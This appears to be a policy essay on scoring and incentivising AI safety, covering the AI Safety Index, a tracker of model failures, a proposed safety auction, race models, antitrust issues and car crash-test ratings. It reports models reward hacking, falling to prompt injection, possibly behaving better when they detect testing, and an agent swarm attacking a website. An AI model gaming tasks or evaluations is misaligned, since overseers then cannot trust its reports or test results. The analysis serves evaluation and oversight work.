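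The Institute has also changed what it measures. It cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included two tests of how well models resist attack. The December edition dropped both and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also increased the indicators for information sharing from six to ten. One of the new ones was whether a company had endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator measures a company's politics more than the safety of its models. In 2026 the Institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

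The panel has also changed, and only four reviewers have served on all four editions. If four people grade every domain and a newcomer who marks a full letter lower replaces one of them, every company's score falls by 0.25 without any change in its conduct. That is more than the 0.22 Meta gained between December 2025 and July 2026.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. In July 2025 the Institute acknowledged that it was grading companies on self-governance and disclosure, which are less customary in China, where developers already had AI regulations to follow. By December reviewers were giving Chinese companies credit for practices that domestic rules require, such as labeling AI-generated content. This credit may explain the rise but not the fall, because the Institute briefed reviewers on Chinese law again in 2026.

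Letter grades can make small changes look important. In July 2026, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade from C+ to C and put a downward arrow next to it on the scorecard. The Institute still lists the grade as C+ in one place in its text.

### Why Meta rose and xAI fell

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Meta would have come fourth even with its December score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below 0.9. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell. A developer can therefore climb a ranking without becoming safer, or even while getting worse.

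| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Meta disclosed more. It ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025 but answered the next one, as the Institute had advised, and it published a framework with more detail on how its models might cause harm. Some of its practices also seem to have changed. Reviewers credited Meta with more testing, both by its own staff and by outsiders, and it now pays people who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. But the Institute cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that it is true.

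Meta's grade fell in only one domain, the one meant to cover outcomes instead of promises. Reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. But the Institute had just added two indicators to this domain, so Meta may have lost marks because reviewers were now looking at more kinds of harm, rather than because its products had become more harmful.

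The clearest change with xAI was its failure to reply to the survey, which it had answered for every earlier edition. The Institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that does not reply can lose marks in several domains at once. Reviewers also criticized xAI's practices. They found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could help automate AI research and no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision. They also cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors on a large scale. The reports did not affect xAI's letter grade for current harms, which was already an F.

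### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer, came last in its first appearance, even though the European Union has the broadest AI law. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to a report carried by NDTV. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, while the top three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep their leading models closed.

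Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but the developer of an open model can't do any of this with copies people have already downloaded. One indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is much harder when users have their own copy. Mistral has little reason to try to raise its grade on that indicator if the only way to do so is to give up open models.

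But releasing open models doesn't explain most of Mistral's failures. A company that gives its models away can still publish a safety framework, set up a channel for whistleblowers and answer a survey. Tegmark told AFP that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both ranked above xAI. Because developers can't recall an open model, they have more reason to test it thoroughly before release, and grading open models more leniently would hide a real difference in risk.

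### What companies did with the advice

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told each company how to raise its next score "with relatively modest effort", and later editions of the scorecard show which companies followed the advice.

The Institute advised Anthropic, the leader in its ranking, to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By December Anthropic had given the Institute more details and promised a public version, and by July 2026, within a year of the advice, the policy was public. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice. None of them had published a full policy by July 2026, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details. OpenAI had published its own policy only after journalists revealed that it contained highly restrictive clauses against criticizing the company.

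The Institute advised Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. A year later the company, by then called Z.ai, still had none. The Institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling the superhuman AI it hopes to build. In 2026 reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

Anthropic also gave up two practices that had helped it rank first. In July 2025 the Institute praised it for running the only biological-risk trials with human participants and for not training its models on users' data. By December, Anthropic's latest risk assessment included no such trial, and the company was moving towards training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score still rose slightly. By July 2026 no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the Institute examined. Anthropic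 reasonably objects that these trials take too long, but public praise did not keep it running them or persuade its rivals to start.

Even when a company did what the Institute wanted, it may have had other reasons. Meta got an F in December 2024, published its first safety framework in February 2025 and got a D that July. The framework met a deadline that Meta had accepted at the Seoul summit, before the Index existed. The Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Its reviewers noticed Meta's new interest in the dangers of advanced AI after the company's leadership changed.

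To isolate the effect of the ranking, a researcher would need either similar developers that nobody had ranked, or a ranking that some developers faced earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their safety. The Index offers neither. The Institute chooses companies largely because they are at the frontier, so the companies it leaves out already differed from those it ranks.

The survey is an exception, because only the Institute sends it out and no law requires a reply. Five of eight companies replied in 2025 and five of nine in 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both earned credit in December 2025 for completing the survey, and Meta completed the next one after the Institute urged it to. So the Index can probably persuade some companies to talk to the Institute, but it has less influence over companies that don't care about their grade.

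Tegmark doesn't claim that the race to the top has begun. When the July 2025 edition came out, he said that self-regulation wasn't working and that the only solution was legally binding standards like those for medicine, food and airplanes. A year later, according to Axios, he described the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff".

### Scoring documents

In 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and researchers then scored the policies against a list of best practices. No company met more than 82 percent of them. This score isn't comparable to the C that was the top grade in the first AI Safety Index about a year later, because the two measure different things. A policy can earn credit for including a practice before anyone has checked that the company follows it. Researchers also can't tell from a single round of scoring whether it led companies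 to improve.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Disclosure is all the index is meant to measure, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a dangerous model. A higher average in a later edition might mean that developers had become more open, or that the researchers had changed how they collected or scored the information. Even if developers had become more open, the higher average wouldn't establish that the index was the reason.

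The AI Safety Index assesses documents, practice and behavior. Only four of its 37 indicators are results of benchmark tests on the models, and reviewers described passing such tests as "basic functionality". Most of the other indicators concern what companies publish, promise or report.

A safety framework can receive a higher grade while becoming less binding. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers valued the framework's detailed definitions and risk tiers and its provision for outside review. A reader could find the new text better written, and even more honest, and still doubt that a company with weaker commitments should receive a higher safety grade.

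OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows the difference between assessing risks and preventing them. It led the risk assessment domain because it tested for a broader range of dangers and used a variety of outside testers, but that same month a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its C+ wasn't necessarily wrong, since that grade doesn't guarantee safety and other developers might have done worse with equally capable agents. But a bank or hospital choosing a supplier would want to know how the agents behave, as well as how carefully OpenAI looks for risks.

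Other scorecards may not provide much independent confirmation of the Index. It takes its safety framework indicators, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of frameworks. It also uses AI Lab Watch, a website on which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman tracks developers' safety work. Agreement among these scorecards may partly reflect this shared information. Scorecards can also stop being updated, and developers have little reason to improve for a new grade that may never be published. When the Institute published its July 2026 edition, AI Lab Watch had not been updated since September 2025.

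### Scoring behavior

Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker tests models and publishes how often they fail. According to iAfrica, it covers 17 benchmarks and is meant to collect independent results in one place, since most public safety data comes from the developers' own tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes it will start a race to the top on safety.

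One group of tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without completing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

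Another group measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google did best here. With up to 15 attempts, attackers took control of its Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 percent of cases and its Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5 percent. For Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the figure was 94.3 percent.

Google's models came near the bottom of one list and at the top of the other. A customer couldn't see this from a single grade for the whole company, like the C that Google DeepMind has in the AI Safety Index. Someone who wants an agent to read email from strangers should care most about prompt injection, while someone who wants an agent to write software and report truthfully whether it works should worry more about reward hacking. Separate results for each model and danger help buyers see what they are getting and give developers a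 particular fault to fix.

The tracker also bears on Mistral's complaint. Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, and Kolter thinks a company self-hosting an open model needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The tests can be run on both kinds of model, and they don't depend on whether the developer has a whistleblowing policy or answers surveys.

But Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it tests. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced a $40 million investment in the company and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* also names Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance as clients and reports that Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public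 evaluations itself and controls the findings.

Gray Swan doesn't seem to have simply favored the companies it works with. Google and xAI are clients, but did badly on reward hacking. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks, but Nvidia's model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection. Some clients, however, had Gray Swan's help in finding weaknesses before release. About 15,000 security specialists attack models on its platform, and the company uses what they learn to train an automated attacker. A model whose developer has fixed the faults found this way may do well on Gray Swan's tests without being equally resistant to attackers who use other methods. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks harmful outputs, so it may gain customers when its tracker reveals dangerous models.

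Even an impartial test covers only some of the ways a model can fail. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test would make them look stronger than they are. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

The December results are a first measurement, so they can't show whether developers respond to the tracker. If Gray Swan keeps some of its tests unchanged and Google's next Flash model cheats on far fewer of the scenarios, that would be better evidence of safer behavior than a higher grade for a policy document. Even then, only Google could say whether the tracker was the reason.

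## A proposed auction that rewards the safer model

A developer can lose some goodwill over a private scorecard, but the scorecard's publisher can't pay the developer or stop it from releasing a model. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme in which a regulator does both.

The regulator announces a minimum safety score, a deadline and a premium, which might be a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safe, then submits the model. The regulator tests every model and bars any that scores below the minimum. It pairs the remaining models at random, and the developer of the safer model in each pair wins the premium. The other developer can still release its model.

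The scheme combines a minimum standard with a reward for the safer model, so a developer can't win with a model that is safer than its rival's but still below the minimum. It is an all-pay auction, meaning that every entrant pays its bid whether it wins or loses. The bid is what the developer spends on safety, which it can't recover if the regulator rejects its model.

### Why a minimum alone gets bare compliance

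Bornstein and colleagues first consider a regulator that sets a minimum safety level, which costs p to reach, and offers no premium. A developer that spends less than p wastes its money, because the regulator bars the model. A developer that spends exactly p can release the model and earns the value of the release minus p. Each dollar beyond p lowers its profit by a dollar. A developer therefore does best by spending exactly p if releasing the model is worth more than that, and by staying out otherwise.

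This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds whatever rival developers do. The theorem doesn't account for customers, recruits or lawsuits, any of which might give a developer a reason to do more than the law requires.

### How the premium raises the bid

The premium gives a developer a reason to spend more than p, because a higher score improves its chance of beating the model it meets. The developer doesn't know how much its rival wants the premium, but it does know how these values vary across developers. Let v be what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(v) the share of entrants who value it at less than v. The second theorem gives the developer's best bid:

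b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Developers who value the premium more spend more, so a developer with value v beats every rival with a lower value and wins with probability F(v). Its expected winnings are vF(v). Of this, the developer keeps the integral as profit and spends the rest on safety, on top of p. These bids form an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can do better by bidding differently while its rivals follow the formula.

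The formula simplifies if the developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. (Bornstein and colleagues use a scale on which releasing a model and winning the premium are together worth at most 1.) Then F(v) is 2v, the expected winnings are 2v², the integral is v², and the bid is p + v².

Suppose that reaching the minimum costs 0.4, and that a developer values the premium at 0.3 and the release of its model at 0.5. Its best bid is 0.4 + 0.09 = 0.49, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning the premium. Its expected gain is 0.5 from the release plus 0.18 from the premium, minus the 0.49 it spends, or 0.19.

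| Developer spends | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 0.44 | 40% | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 0.56 | 80% | 0.18 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 0.15 |

The premium can also bring in developers that would otherwise stay out. If releasing the model were worth only 0.35, the developer would lose 0.05 by meeting a minimum that cost 0.4. With the premium, it could expect to gain 0.04, so it would enter.

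Random pairing can be unfair. The second-safest model wins nothing if it is paired with the safest, which happens one time in three when there are four entrants. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that the regulator could repeat the draw many times and pay each developer a share of the premium equal to its share of wins. They also suggest paying by rank, so that the developer in the middle gets half the premium.

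### Where the reported gains come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent, compared with a minimum alone. These figures come from computed equilibria, not observations of developers. The researchers assumed two possible distributions of values and calculated what developers would do under each, with cheaper and more expensive minimums. They also simulated 100,000 auctions and confirmed that a developer earns less if it bids up to 50 percent above or below the formula. The simulations check the algebra, but they can't show that real companies would bid this way.

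The figures are approximate even within the model, because Bornstein and colleagues draw rivals from all developers whose total value exceeds p, including some that would lose money by entering.

The 20 percent increase is also in spending, not safety. In the simplified case, the average developer spends 0.083 more than the minimum. That is 21 percent extra when the minimum costs 0.4, but only 10 percent when it costs 0.8.

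How much safety the extra money buys depends on the technology. Bornstein and colleagues tested this link once with real models, which were image classifiers that predicted people's gender from photographs. When they raised the share of training pictures showing people from a racial minority from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. But going from 5 to 10 percent lowered the measure by only 0.2, while going from 10 to 15 percent lowered it by 3.3. A fifth more spending could therefore buy a lot of safety or hardly any. The test also measured fairness in classifying photographs, which is very different from preventing a model from helping with a biological weapon.

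The rise in participation may not be good for safety. Each additional participant releases a model it would otherwise have kept off the market. This gives customers more choice but adds a model that criminals could misuse, even if it has passed the regulator's tests.

A bigger problem is that the comparison sets a regulator that pays a premium against one that pays nothing, so some or all of the improvement could come from the money rather than the competition. A regulator could instead pay the premium to every developer that reaches a second, higher level of safety, whatever its rivals do. Suppose reaching this level costs 0.65 in the simplified case and every developer enters. The half of developers who value the premium at more than 0.25 would aim for the higher level, and the rest would stop at the minimum.

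| | Average spending on safety | Developers who get the premium | Average value of premiums per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum only | 0.400 | none | 0 |
| Auction | 0.483 | half | 0.167 |
| Fixed bonus for the higher level | 0.525 | half | 0.188 |

The fixed bonus produces 50 percent more extra spending than the auction but costs only about 13 percent more. The regulator doesn't need to choose the level precisely, since any level that costs between about 0.51 and 0.79 would lead to higher average spending than the auction. But it needs a rough idea of what developers can achieve and what that would cost them. The auction doesn't require this knowledge, and it moves almost every developer at least slightly above the minimum, whereas the fixed bonus leaves half of them at the minimum.

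### What the regulator would have to get right

The premium has to be large compared with what developers earn from their models. Bornstein and colleagues give a $10,000 tax credit as an example, and suppose Google might expect $3 billion from releasing a new Gemini model. No developer would spend more to win the premium than it is worth, so this credit would lead each company to spend at most an extra $10,000 on safety.

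In the paper's calculations, the premium makes up a quarter of a developer's total value on average. For a model worth $3 billion without the premium, the premium would be $1 billion, a hundred times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing center.

Faster approval may be a more realistic reward. If the $3 billion came in evenly over a year, releasing the model a month earlier might be worth as much as $250 million. But the regulator would have to avoid speeding up the review by making it less thorough.

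The regulator also has to reduce safety to a single reliable score. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as evidence that this is practical, but the Index mostly grades companies on their documents and promises. Even if the regulator tested the models directly, it would still have to decide how to weigh one danger against another. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI did best at avoiding reward hacking and Google did best at resisting prompt injection, so which of the two won could depend on which danger the regulator considered more important.

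Another assumption is that spending more always makes a model safer, and at the same rate for every developer. In practice, a company with better researchers might build a safer model for less money. The formula also assumes that a developer knows nothing about its rival except the population the rival is drawn from, but frontier developers are few and know a good deal about one another.

When one developer values the premium much more than its rival does, both have less reason to spend on safety. Suppose everyone knows that one developer values the premium at 0.3 and its only rival values it at 0.05. The rival won't spend more than 0.05 above the minimum, so the first developer never needs to spend more than that either. Under the formula, it would have spent 0.09.

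Finally, Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. This lets a developer predict its score and decide how much to spend, but it also lets the developer train its model for the test. The researchers leave the design of the testing to future work, and suggest that the regulator could get access to the model itself and rely on audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers honest.

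### When a higher score is cheaper than a safer model

Suppose a developer can raise its score by preparing the model for the test, much as some carmakers did with diesel emissions, at a third of the cost of raising it through real safety work. The table shows what the developer from the earlier example would do if all its rivals had the same shortcut. It measures both the score and actual safety by what each would cost to achieve through real safety work.

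| Points available from test preparation | Spent on safety | Spent on preparation | Score | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Up to 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |

In the second row, the regulator sees the same score as in the first, but the model is less safe than the minimum of 0.40 was meant to guarantee. The premium still improves safety. Without it, the developer would stop at a score of 0.40 and an actual safety of 0.25. Once the developer has used up the shortcut, it can raise its score further only by making the model safer.

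In the third row, the premium does no good because the developer never runs out of inexpensive ways to raise its score without making the model safer. The regulator would see scores well above the minimum and might conclude that the auction was a great success.

The shortcut also penalizes honest developers. In the second row, a developer that refused to prepare for the test would have to spend 0.10 more than its rivals to get the same score.

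### Rewards and punishments in a race

The auction punishes developers by barring unsafe models and rewards them with the premium. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of incentive in a model of a technology race.

Two developers compete to be the first to dominate some field with AI. A careful developer pays for safety precautions and moves at speed 1. A hasty one saves that money and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish takes a large prize, and the two share it if they tie. But a developer that wins through haste may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

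Two hasty developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so haste is better for the pair when the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/s. But a hasty developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so haste remains attractive to each developer even when both would be better off being careful. Without incentives, care prevails only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

If haste makes a developer 50 percent faster, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Incentives could help between these limits, where developers choose haste even though both would be better off taking care.

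In the model, competitors rather than a regulator provide the incentives. A careful developer can slow down a hasty rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it.

Han and colleagues find that between the two limits, punishment usually reduces haste at least as well as reward. Punishment can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the rival, whereas a reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. Reward does better only when it slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more, as when a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to give another 3. Developers who give rewards also stay rare, because other careful developers accept the rewards, give none in return, and get ahead.

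Below the lower limit, strong punishment can make developers careful when everyone in the race would benefit more from moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and find that rewards don't cause it. They therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high.

But their calculation includes only what happens to the racers. In the model, a disaster wipes out the hasty developer's winnings and harms nobody else, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can be acceptable. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, care would be worthwhile at far lower levels of risk, and much of what is over-regulation in the model would be sensible. This objection weakens the case for rewards under uncertainty more than it weakens the finding that punishment usually works at least as well. That finding also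 fits the earlier two-developer example, in which a fine made both developers careful at a lower threshold than a prize did.

### Keeping safety methods from rivals

One of the rewards in Han and colleagues' model is sharing knowledge with a careful rival. An auction would discourage this sharing because it is a tournament, economists' term for a contest over rank, in which a contestant gains as much from its rivals' failures as from its own improvement.

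Suppose a developer discovers a safety technique that would raise its chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent if kept secret. Publishing the technique would let rivals catch up and return that chance to 60 percent. If the premium is worth 0.3, publishing lowers the developer's expected winnings by 0.09, even though it would make every model safer.

Random pairing helps a little when developers share techniques privately. With six entrants, a developer has a one in five chance of meeting any particular rival, so it will seldom lose the premium by helping that rival. But pairing makes no difference if the developer publishes its technique, since every possible opponent can then use it.

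Developers already share some safety work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes how, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead argues that such cooperation could go further. For example, developers could tell one another about accidents and near misses so that they don't all make the same mistakes.

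In an auction, a developer that reported a near miss might help its next opponent score higher. No regulator has run such an auction for AI, so nobody knows how much sharing would stop. Developers would still have other reasons to share, such as their reputation among researchers.

The regulator could compensate developers for what they lose by sharing. In the example, a credit worth more than 0.09 would make it worthwhile to publish the technique. The regulator might pay the credit whenever a rival adopted the technique and scored higher. But it would then have to judge who had invented each technique and whether the technique had helped, and developers might publish many trivial methods in the hope of being paid. The fixed bonus for reaching a higher level is a simpler way to avoid penalizing sharing, because a developer keeps its bonus when a rival also earns one.

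### Agreeing to stop at the minimum

Developers could also collude. Suppose they all secretly agree to spend exactly 0.40, and the regulator breaks ties with a coin toss. The developer in the example would then expect to gain 0.25 instead of 0.19, because it wins half the time without paying for any extra safety. Every developer that values the premium at less than 0.5 would gain from the agreement. The regulator would award as many premiums as before but get only the bare compliance it would get with no premium.

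Each developer would be tempted to break the agreement by spending slightly more to guarantee a win. But with published scores and only a few entrants, the others would notice and could retaliate in the next auction.

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former US antitrust official, told reporters that AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to introduce safety measures.

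An auction therefore needs antitrust law that stops developers from agreeing on how safe to be but lets them teach one another how to be safer. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their benefits, but for most other agreements they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead thinks joint testing and the sharing of accident reports would probably survive this weighing, but courts might automatically condemn a binding agreement to pause development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) also warns that courts could see an agreement to slow development as a limit on output.

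Even if most safety cooperation is legal, the risk of a long lawsuit may put companies off. Felstead suggests several remedies:

- Congress could extend a law that already protects joint research from automatic condemnation.
- It could also exempt the exchange of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, since they withdrew the old ones in December 2024.
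- A group of developers could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before they carry it out.

Amato's (2026) *FTC and DOJ request public comments on the development of new* reports that the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026. In September, Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI said it could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for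 safety cooperation but has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, for a legal exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. An exemption this narrow would let a developer warn its rivals about a danger without letting them all agree to do only the minimum on safety. A broader exemption for "safety coordination" might protect that kind of agreement too.

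Developers could also use the minimum to keep competitors out. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a rival's model passes it. The regulator would need developers' expertise to design a good test, but it would have to set the passing score itself.

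## Crash-test ratings for cars

No regulator has tried the auction, but public bodies and insurers have compared cars on safety since 1979. Cars crash often enough for researchers to check whether better-rated cars protect people better, so crash-test ratings offer much firmer evidence about competition on safety than the AI scorecards.

### Who rates cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the legal safety standards for cars and also rates them through its New Car Assessment Program. When the program began, the legal standard required protection in a frontal crash at 30 mph. NHTSA ran its comparative tests at 35 mph to see which cars exceeded the requirement, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2019). The extra 5 mph increases the crash energy by 36 percent.

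NHTSA released its first crash-test results at a press conference in 1979. Japanese carmakers, whose cars had done badly, came with prepared statements about how they were upgrading them, according to an insider's account published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety program. The first *Car Book*, a guide that gave each tested car a pass or a fail, followed soon after. Its author told a reporter, in an article reposted by Kids and Cars, that the majority "simply failed". NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* dates star ratings to 1993.

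Euro NCAP, a government-backed program set up in 1996, does similar work in Europe. The third major rater, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), belongs to American insurers, who pay for much of the damage when cars crash. It has rated cars since 1995, mainly in types of crash that the government doesn't test. Whatever its rating from any of the three programs, a car must meet legal minimum standards to be sold, and one that meets them can stay on sale even with the worst possible rating.

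### How a crash becomes a grade

In the original IIHS side test, which ran from 2003 to 2022, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hit the driver's side at 31 mph. Two dummies, each the size of a small woman, sat in the driver's seat and behind it. Engineers measured how far the crash pushed in the post between the doors, whether the dummies' heads hit anything hard, and the forces on each dummy's body. They graded each measurement and converted the grades to penalty points. Teoh and Lund list these points in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* as follows.

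| Measurement | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle structure | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Head protection, each dummy | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Head and neck injury, each dummy | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Torso injury, each dummy | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Pelvis and leg injury, each dummy | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

A car with up to 6 points was rated good overall, one with 8 to 20 acceptable, one with 22 to 32 marginal, and one with more than 32 poor. A poor rating for the head and neck or the torso also ruled out any overall grade above marginal. For example, a car rated good on everything except the driver's torso, where it was marginal, got 10 points and an acceptable grade. A car whose only fault was a marginal rating for structure got 6 points and was still rated good overall.

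Euro NCAP's early star ratings, by contrast, added up points for good performance. A car could earn 16 points in a frontal crash and 18 in a side crash, and it gained a star at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. By May 2000 no car had reached the 32 points needed for five stars.

### Do better-rated cars protect people?

Teoh and Lund, who worked at IIHS, compared the side ratings with deaths on American roads from 2000 to 2009. Among drivers in left-side crashes recorded by police, 347 of every 100,000 died in cars rated poor for driver protection, compared with 92 of every 100,000 in cars rated good. After Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, a driver in a good car was 70 percent less likely to die than one in a poor car. Side airbags can't explain the gap, because every car in the study had them as standard.

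Teoh and Lund also found that when they considered all the measurements together, only the grade for the car's structure predicted deaths. Yet the points system penalized a weak structure less than a bad torso measurement, and allowed a car with a marginal structure to be rated good overall. IIHS could learn which measurement predicted deaths only because it had hundreds of deaths to compare with its grades.

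Per registered vehicle, people in good cars were 68 percent less likely to die in a crash on their own side of the car, but they were also 57 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash and 65 percent less likely to die in a rear one. A side test should not predict deaths in rear crashes almost as well as deaths in side crashes. Teoh and Lund think that a stronger structure helps in every kind of crash, which is plausible, but good cars may also have had more careful drivers or other safety equipment. If such differences explained the whole gap in frontal deaths, better side protection would account for only about a 26 percent reduction in side-crash deaths.

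Frontal test ratings are less strongly linked to real-world deaths. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) reports a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated cars, but the trend wasn't uniform across vehicle groups or always statistically significant. IIHS (2025) now estimates that a driver in a better-rated car is 46 percent less likely to die in a head-on collision with a similar vehicle.

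In 2012 IIHS added the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. That figure is far below 70 percent, but it covers all frontal crashes, most of which don't resemble the test, and almost all the cars had already done well in the older frontal test.

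In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, the Swedish researchers Lie and Tingvall (2002) checked Euro NCAP's star ratings by comparing drivers in two-car collisions, a method that doesn't require knowing how fast the cars were going. They divided the number of crashes that killed or severely injured the rated car's driver by the number that killed or severely injured the other driver. The ratio was 0.65 for four-star cars (31 to 48) and 0.92 for two-star cars (135 to 146). Heavier cars do better in collisions, and correcting for weight narrowed the gap to 0.70 for four-star cars and 0.89 for two-star cars. Overall, they concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

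The stars made no difference to minor injuries, and the four-star result rests on only 59 crashes. Lie and Tingvall also warn that the correlation doesn't prove the stars predict how any particular model will perform. A company that cares about safety will probably make cars that do well in the tests, but a car designed purely for the tests might not protect people well in real crashes.

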